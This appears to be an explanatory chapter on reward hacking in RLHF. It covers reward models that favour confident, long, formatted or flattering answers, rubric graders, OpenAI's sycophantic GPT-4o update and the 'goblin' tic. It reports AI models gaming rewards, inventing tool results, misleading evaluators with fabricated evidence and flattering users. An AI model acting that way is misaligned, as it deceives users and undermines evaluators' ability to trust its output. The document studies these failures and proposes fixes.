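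Behaviour that depends on tools can still be predictable. The rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198.2. All these rates depend on the grading model's judgement, and the sample excludes business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Tools are hard to simulate realistically because their output depends on the state of the outside world, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI employees and asked a third model to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the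 researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

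## Language models rewarded for sounding confident

Annotators who compare answers for RLHF can tell immediately which of two answers sounds more confident, but checking which is right takes much longer. If they tend to mark down answers that hedge with phrases such as "I'm not certain, but", the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower. Training on those scores then makes the language model hedge less, even when its answer is wrong.

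How much this pays depends on how often the grader notices mistakes. Suppose that a confident answer earns a bonus of $b$ for its tone but loses 1 if the grader notices that it is wrong, while a hedged answer earns no bonus and loses nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the grader notices a fraction $d$ of errors, confident phrasing changes the expected reward by

$$b - d\,(1-p)$$

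If a grader can't check answers, $d$ is 0, so confident phrasing gains $b$ whether the model knows the answer or is guessing. When $b$ is 0.2 and the grader notices every error, confident phrasing raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. If the grader notices half of the errors, this threshold falls to 60%. If the grader notices fewer than one error in five, confident phrasing raises the expected reward even when the answer is certainly wrong.

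Rewarding a language model for sounding confident damages its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

### Annotators and hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of preferred and rejected answers for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Those of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators therefore favoured plain statements over both hedges and phrases like "I'm certain".

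These differences are small, and the comparison does not control for correctness. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. The annotators may therefore have seemed to dislike hedges partly because they preferred correct answers.

That explanation can't account for how a reward model trained on these datasets scored hedges. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". No reply named a city, so none could be right or wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the usual formula for reward models, the gap of 5.89 between a plain opening and a hedge corresponds to a predicted preference of more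 than 99% for the plain opening, far stronger than the annotators' preference. Replies that break off after a few words are unlike most of a reward model's training data, so the size of the gap may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers, but its direction matches the annotators' bias.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after RLHF in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2 family. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. These were finished products that may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence that RLHF caused the change than a controlled training run would be.

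A model can mislead people without saying "I'm certain." In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the beginning of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. Training that only removes hedges therefore makes a model's mistakes more believable.

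Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In another version of the game, five of the first 20 answers were confidently wrong, and participants made the right choice only 76% of the time in those rounds. They reached 86% in the remaining 30 rounds, when the system's wording was a reliable guide again. A group that had instead faced five needlessly hedged answers recovered to 98%.

### Errors hidden by an assertive tone

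Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, in order to separate tone from content. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

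| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. If the two columns are comparable, the crowdworkers noticed at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. With a bonus of 0.2 and a grader who notices only 9% of errors, confident phrasing raises the expected reward at every level of knowledge.

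Hosking and colleagues checked about 60 answers for each instruction, too few to determine how much tone affected the true error rate, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. They also observe that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Other crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality, and their ratings correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may strike people as more assertive. They also found that answers from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than equally well-rated answers from a model trained on preference scores without RLHF. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

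### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed only the confidence stated with each answer. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. To each answer they added a line giving a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

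ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the high-confidence version higher for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. When Leng and colleagues attached high confidence to the worse answer in each pair and low confidence to the better one, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs, compared with only 8% without the added lines. A second model, trained directly on preferences, favoured high confidence in only about 60% of cases, so the strength of the bias varies between models.

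Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. The first retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with high and low confidence attached. This raises the score for high confidence on answers people preferred and for low confidence on answers they rejected. Before retraining, the reward model in their main experiment gave low confidence the higher score on 6% of rejected answers. Retraining increased that to 62%, but many rejected answers still scored higher with high confidence attached.

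The second repair leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the answer, and then adjusts the score according to the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence line and $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores. If an answer scores 1 above the average, claiming full confidence adds 1 and claiming none subtracts 1. If an answer scores 1 below the average, these effects reverse.

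The table shows results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before answering. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. To compute the calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA calibration error |
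|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 54.8% | 0.44 | 41.7% | 0.44 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 73.9% | 0.26 | 41.1% | 0.47 |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 74.3% | 0.26 | 40.8% | 0.55 |
| The same, with retrained reward model | 77.0% | 0.19 | 43.7% | 0.43 |
| RLHF with adjusted scores | 76.4% | 0.15 | 46.8% | 0.33 |

Ordinary RLHF had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' full results, although they summarise it as harmful. Across two models, two ways of prompting and six datasets, the calibration error rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13. The error can fall without the model becoming less confident. On GSM8K, for example, the model answered correctly much more often, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence.

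The third row is a more direct test of the loophole, because a model can earn a bonus for stated confidence only if it is asked to state its confidence during training. After this training, calibration error was higher than before RLHF in 15 of the 24 comparisons, lower in eight and unchanged in one.

The repairs worked more consistently. Retraining the reward model lowered calibration error relative to ordinary RLHF in 23 of 24 comparisons, and adjusting the scores did so in all 24, with little effect on accuracy or general chat benchmarks. However, stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. On GSM8K, both repaired models in the table gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

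The adjustment formula may be partly responsible. The reward changes linearly with $s$, so the best claim is always 0 or 10, never 6, even for a model that is 60% sure. Which extreme is best depends on whether the model's expected score is above or below the average.

### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes it harder for people to recognise and reject a model's confident but wrong answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the story, which typically ran to several thousand words. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test them. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

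The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other from people's verdicts on arguments like those in the task. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest of their tests, which numbered 34 on average. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

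RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their output more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Approval of wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
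| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the programs passed the evaluators' tests but became harder to read. Like the robot gripper that only appeared to hold an object, the models improved what the evaluators could see.

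Other researchers later inspected the published code and argued that the question-answering set-up had made this outcome almost inevitable. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the story. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model can still learn to argue well without that information, and this reward encouraged only that.

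The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the language model the whole story. They also used a newer Llama model, rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had when they reran the original code. Access to the whole story therefore explains most of the improvement, but the choice of model and prompts also affected the result.

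The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either and the reward models were meant to share this weakness. They added that shortening texts is common in training software and that they had never prompted or trained the model to deceive. The critics objected that the paper had described its training as standard without mentioning these choices.

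The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so its evidence that people approved more wrong answers still stands. The experiment remains a good demonstration of what RLHF can do when neither the model nor the grader has access to the facts, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when both do, because the model can then earn reward by being right. The programming result is less affected. The critics found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model, and incorrect programs could have earned the reward for passing two easy tests anyway.

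### Grading that rewards guessing

A grader who never makes a mistake can still reward unjustified confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that maximizes its expected score should never say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a general version of this argument, which holds even when it is uncertain how the grader will mark each answer, because some answer has a chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

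The paper applies the argument to benchmarks because developers use benchmark scores to compare their models. It reviews the evaluations on popular leaderboards and finds that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and only a little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no such credit, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. A benchmark doesn't train a model by itself, but training with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive.

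Whether guessing counts as loophole exploitation depends on the task objective. Guessing is the right strategy in a pub quiz, but a patient who asks about a drug dose would rather know that the model is unsure than get a guess.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) changed this incentive in a controlled experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice and trivia questions, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also earned −3 in one version, but 0 in the other. As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more often, while the second declined more often.

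The rewards explain both behaviours. A random guess among four options earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right. A designer can move this threshold by changing the penalty for errors, but has to choose one threshold for all users. The reader also can't tell whether the model was sure of an answer or only just passed the threshold.

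### Rewarding honest confidence

Asking for a probability avoids the single threshold, as long as the reward favors honest answers. Forecasters ensure this with *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. A common example is the *Brier score*, which penalizes a stated probability $q$ by $(q-1)^2$ if the answer is right and by $q^2$ if it is wrong.

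Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this charge from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

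$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.2$ on average by claiming certainty, and 0.36 by claiming 60%. The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule but lacks this second property. Its penalty is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With this penalty, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.07. The model would receive a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

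*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier score's safety to its bound, a maximum penalty of 1. The weight of the penalty also matters. If a designer doubled it but kept the reward for correctness at 1, an honest answer would earn $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ below one half, so deliberate mistakes would again earn more on hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

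| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier charge | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row suggests that the model trained on correctness alone reported almost complete certainty every time, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 in both settings. But the reward didn't favor confident claims, since the researchers asked this model for its confidence only in the final test. The reward didn't encourage calibration either, so the overconfidence is better described as a side effect of training than as an exploited loophole.

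The change in reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning. RLCR also did slightly better than a second model trained only to predict whether the first was right, which had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets.

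Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first trained the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the lowest calibration error but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%.

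The experiments with calibration rewards and repaired reward models all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. They show that changing the reward can improve calibration, but they don't measure how well calibrated the much larger models of 2026 are.

RLCR also depends on a check of the answer, and it trains the model to predict the result of that check. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, so the model learned to estimate its chance of an exact match. Essays and advice have no reference text. A developer could use approval from a person or a reward model instead, but by the same algebra, the best confidence to state would then be the probability of approval. After RLHF with the general reward model, evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved 70% of the wrong answers counted in the table. If their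 approval had served as the check, a perfectly trained model would have received the most reward by stating about 70% confidence, on average, in those wrong answers.

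## Length, formatting, flattery and verbal habits

A *surface feature* is a property of an answer that can change without making the answer more or less correct, such as length, layout, friendliness, a confident tone or the use of favourite words. If the answers people preferred also tended to be longer, length helps a reward model predict what people prefer, even though nobody designed the model to favour long answers.

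Suppose that people chose the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs, because longer answers more often covered the whole question. A reward model that can't judge coverage can still compare lengths. By the usual formula for predicted preferences, it fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The language model can now earn this 0.41 on every question, including those where people would have chosen the shorter answer, and it can do so by padding. Longer answers tended to be better in the training data because the writers had no reason to pad, but the reward gives the language model a reason to do so.

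### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which has answers to open questions rated by people; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has dialogues with automatically generated preferences. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the scores within each group. They attributed any gain in reward not found within the groups to the shift towards longer answers.

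| Training data | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain explained by length | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 98% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 47% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 73% | 0.67 |

The 98% for WebGPT is based on limited data, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 85%. The figure for Stack may be lower because those answers were already close to the length limit. "Explained" is meant in the statistical sense, since a longer answer may also contain more information.

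Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models used in place of human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. The figures for ordinary RLHF were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the length reward produced longer answers on these two datasets, but those answers won less often.

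The preference data favored longer answers only modestly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference for 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But the reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions tended to be correct on pairs where the longer answer had won. Their confident mistakes were usually on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

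Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to limit answer length during reinforcement learning: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty and discarding long answers. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary RLHF, though still longer than before training, but they won only 41% to 49% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF answers. The length penalty and discarding long answers often stopped the model from learning at all.

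Balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer won as often as it lost, had different effects on the three datasets. On Stack, it removed the correlation between length and reward. The trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right about only 52.6% of pairs, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

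*ODIN* (2024) leaves the data unchanged and trains the reward model to give two scores, one that follows length and one that does not. Developers discard the length score before reinforcement learning. The paper reports that this almost eliminated the reward's correlation with length and produced a better language model.

Benchmarks also need correcting for length. AlpacaEval, on which a language model compares chatbots' answers with a baseline, used to give higher marks for longer output. In the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert recalls a model with 7 billion parameters that "beat" GPT-4 there in April 2024 but couldn't compete with frontier models in real use. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, described in *RainbowPO* (2024). A regression predicts the judge's choice from the question, the chatbot and the difference in length,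 so that the effect of length can be removed from the result. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those from Chatbot Arena's users then rose from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction applies only to the published ranking, so a model trained on an uncorrected reward will still write too much.

### Lists and bold type

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a feature such as bold type from answers and had preference models choose between the versions with and without it. A model with no formatting bias would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with a list 76%. ArmoRM, the reward model that favoured high stated confidence, picked bold type 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists. After another reward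 model was retrained against several other biases, the rate at which it picked bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues began with about 71,600 preference pairs, none of which contained bold type or lists. A reward model trained on them picked lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the version with a list always won, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each differed only in the list and no other pair contradicted them.

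The researchers then trained language models with these reward models. In one method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reward model ranks a batch of the language model's answers, and the language model is trained on the best and worst. This increased the use of bold type and lists even when the reward model's training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After the first of three such rounds, which used 20,000 prompts, the model's bias was about as strong as that of a model trained on all 60,000 prompts in one batch, and later rounds strengthened it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the formatting appeared, not its share of the reward gain, so their results can't be compared with the 98% for length.

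They also tested two repairs. The simpler one deletes every pair that contains the formatting, but this removed 57% of the data. The other gives formatting a separate score, as *ODIN* does for length. The table shows how often the reward model picked the formatted version and its accuracy on four kinds of test pairs.

| Repair | Bold | List | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
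| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The separate score removed nearly all of the bias with almost no downside, but only after training was adjusted for how rare bold type is. Many training batches contained none, which made the correction unstable. In an earlier version that corrected for bold type alone, accuracy on ordinary chat fell to 84.2%. Sorting the data and skipping the correction for batches without any bold type solved this.

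### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared five features in the same way: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, the rewriting itself could not explain a preference. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

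Across all features, the preference models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

Part of the cause is in the reward models' training data, where annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. As with length, a small imbalance in the data preceded a much larger bias in the model.

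By contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared scores but did not train a language model on them, so their results show which features a language model could exploit, but not how much of its reward gain each would explain.

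Their fix adds *counterfactual training pairs*. They take a pair in which neither answer has a given feature, such as jargon, rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and keep the original verdict. This teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while accuracy on a general test barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not overvalued either feature to begin with, so the fix overcorrected.

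### Language models as graders

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so developers may use a language model as the grader. Recent graders seem less biased toward long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested graders in March and April 2026 and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them. It warns against concluding that the problem is solved, because it used only one prompt template and one definition of the bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varied between model families, and measured a style bias from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction.

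A grader often works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a particular question. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This leaves less room for general impressions, but the grader can still have biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases to see how training exploits them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the grader's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature. They recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the bonus rose but the score did not.

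The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The table shows the three runs on an instruction-following dataset. An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
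| Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| A rigid format | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |

The more often a feature accompanied good answers, the sooner the model learned to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so the model uses it more and collects the bonus more often. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving the model well below its score of 31.7 before training. Yet the self-praising model scored higher than the model trained without a bonus, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. They suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the same habits. Their planted bonus was large, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how much natural biases matter.

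Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders with naturally occurring flaws. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

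Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. An answer that touches on many topics can easily benefit from all three mistakes.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when grading with the rubric, but preferred those of the model from before training when judging without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria for whether something is present in the answer, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that these criteria were associated with longer answers containing more claims. A checklist can therefore bring back the incentive for length even if the grader does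 not favor longer answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric the model optimises changes from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that this leaves faulty criteria in place, and proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

### When people like the feature

People may want longer and tidier answers, in which case the reward model is right to favour them. Lambert argues that style has value, partly because it is closely tied to what an answer conveys, and that users on average see longer answers as more thorough and trustworthy. The evidence on lists supports him. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and training them to favour lists less reduced their agreement with people. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of votes from Chatbot Arena,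 the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160.

A reward model can still exaggerate a real preference. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged the answers, the preferred ones averaged 325 words and the others 239, a considerably larger gap. Even an accurate preference between two ordinary answers is weak evidence of how people would judge the extreme versions that training may produce. Someone who likes a list of five health benefits, for example, may not want a list in reply to a condolence message.

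Human votes can be exploited in the same way. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena. Lambert describes the entry as a special version tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower when the site tested it. Voters may well have liked the special version's answers, but they were comparing single replies, and a habit that wins one comparison can become tiresome or harmful in daily use.

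### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert's slides show it telling a user who felt like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

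A small change in reward weights can be enough to make a model more flattering. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings favour the flattering reply by 2 points. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid reply's combined score is higher by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. At 40% it is lower by 0.2, and further training makes the model more flattering.

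According to Lambert's slides, the ratings overpowered the main reward. OpenAI more cautiously calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no training run with the ratings removed, so their exact contribution remains unknown.

The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

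By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These changes removed the behaviour but did not fix the reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it also promised to test for flattery before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

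### The goblins

A reward can also encourage a single word. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked OpenAI to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

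The first clue to why ChatGPT mentioned goblins was that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

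The instructions could explain some playfulness, but not why mentions of the creatures increased from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards. With the help of Codex, its coding tool, it collected outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their scores with those of other outputs for the same task. Comparing within a task prevents easy or whimsical tasks from distorting the result. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

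If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The outputs with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Deleting the goblin from an output and scoring it again, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type, would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style. But the audit had the practical advantage of using outputs and scores that training had already produced.

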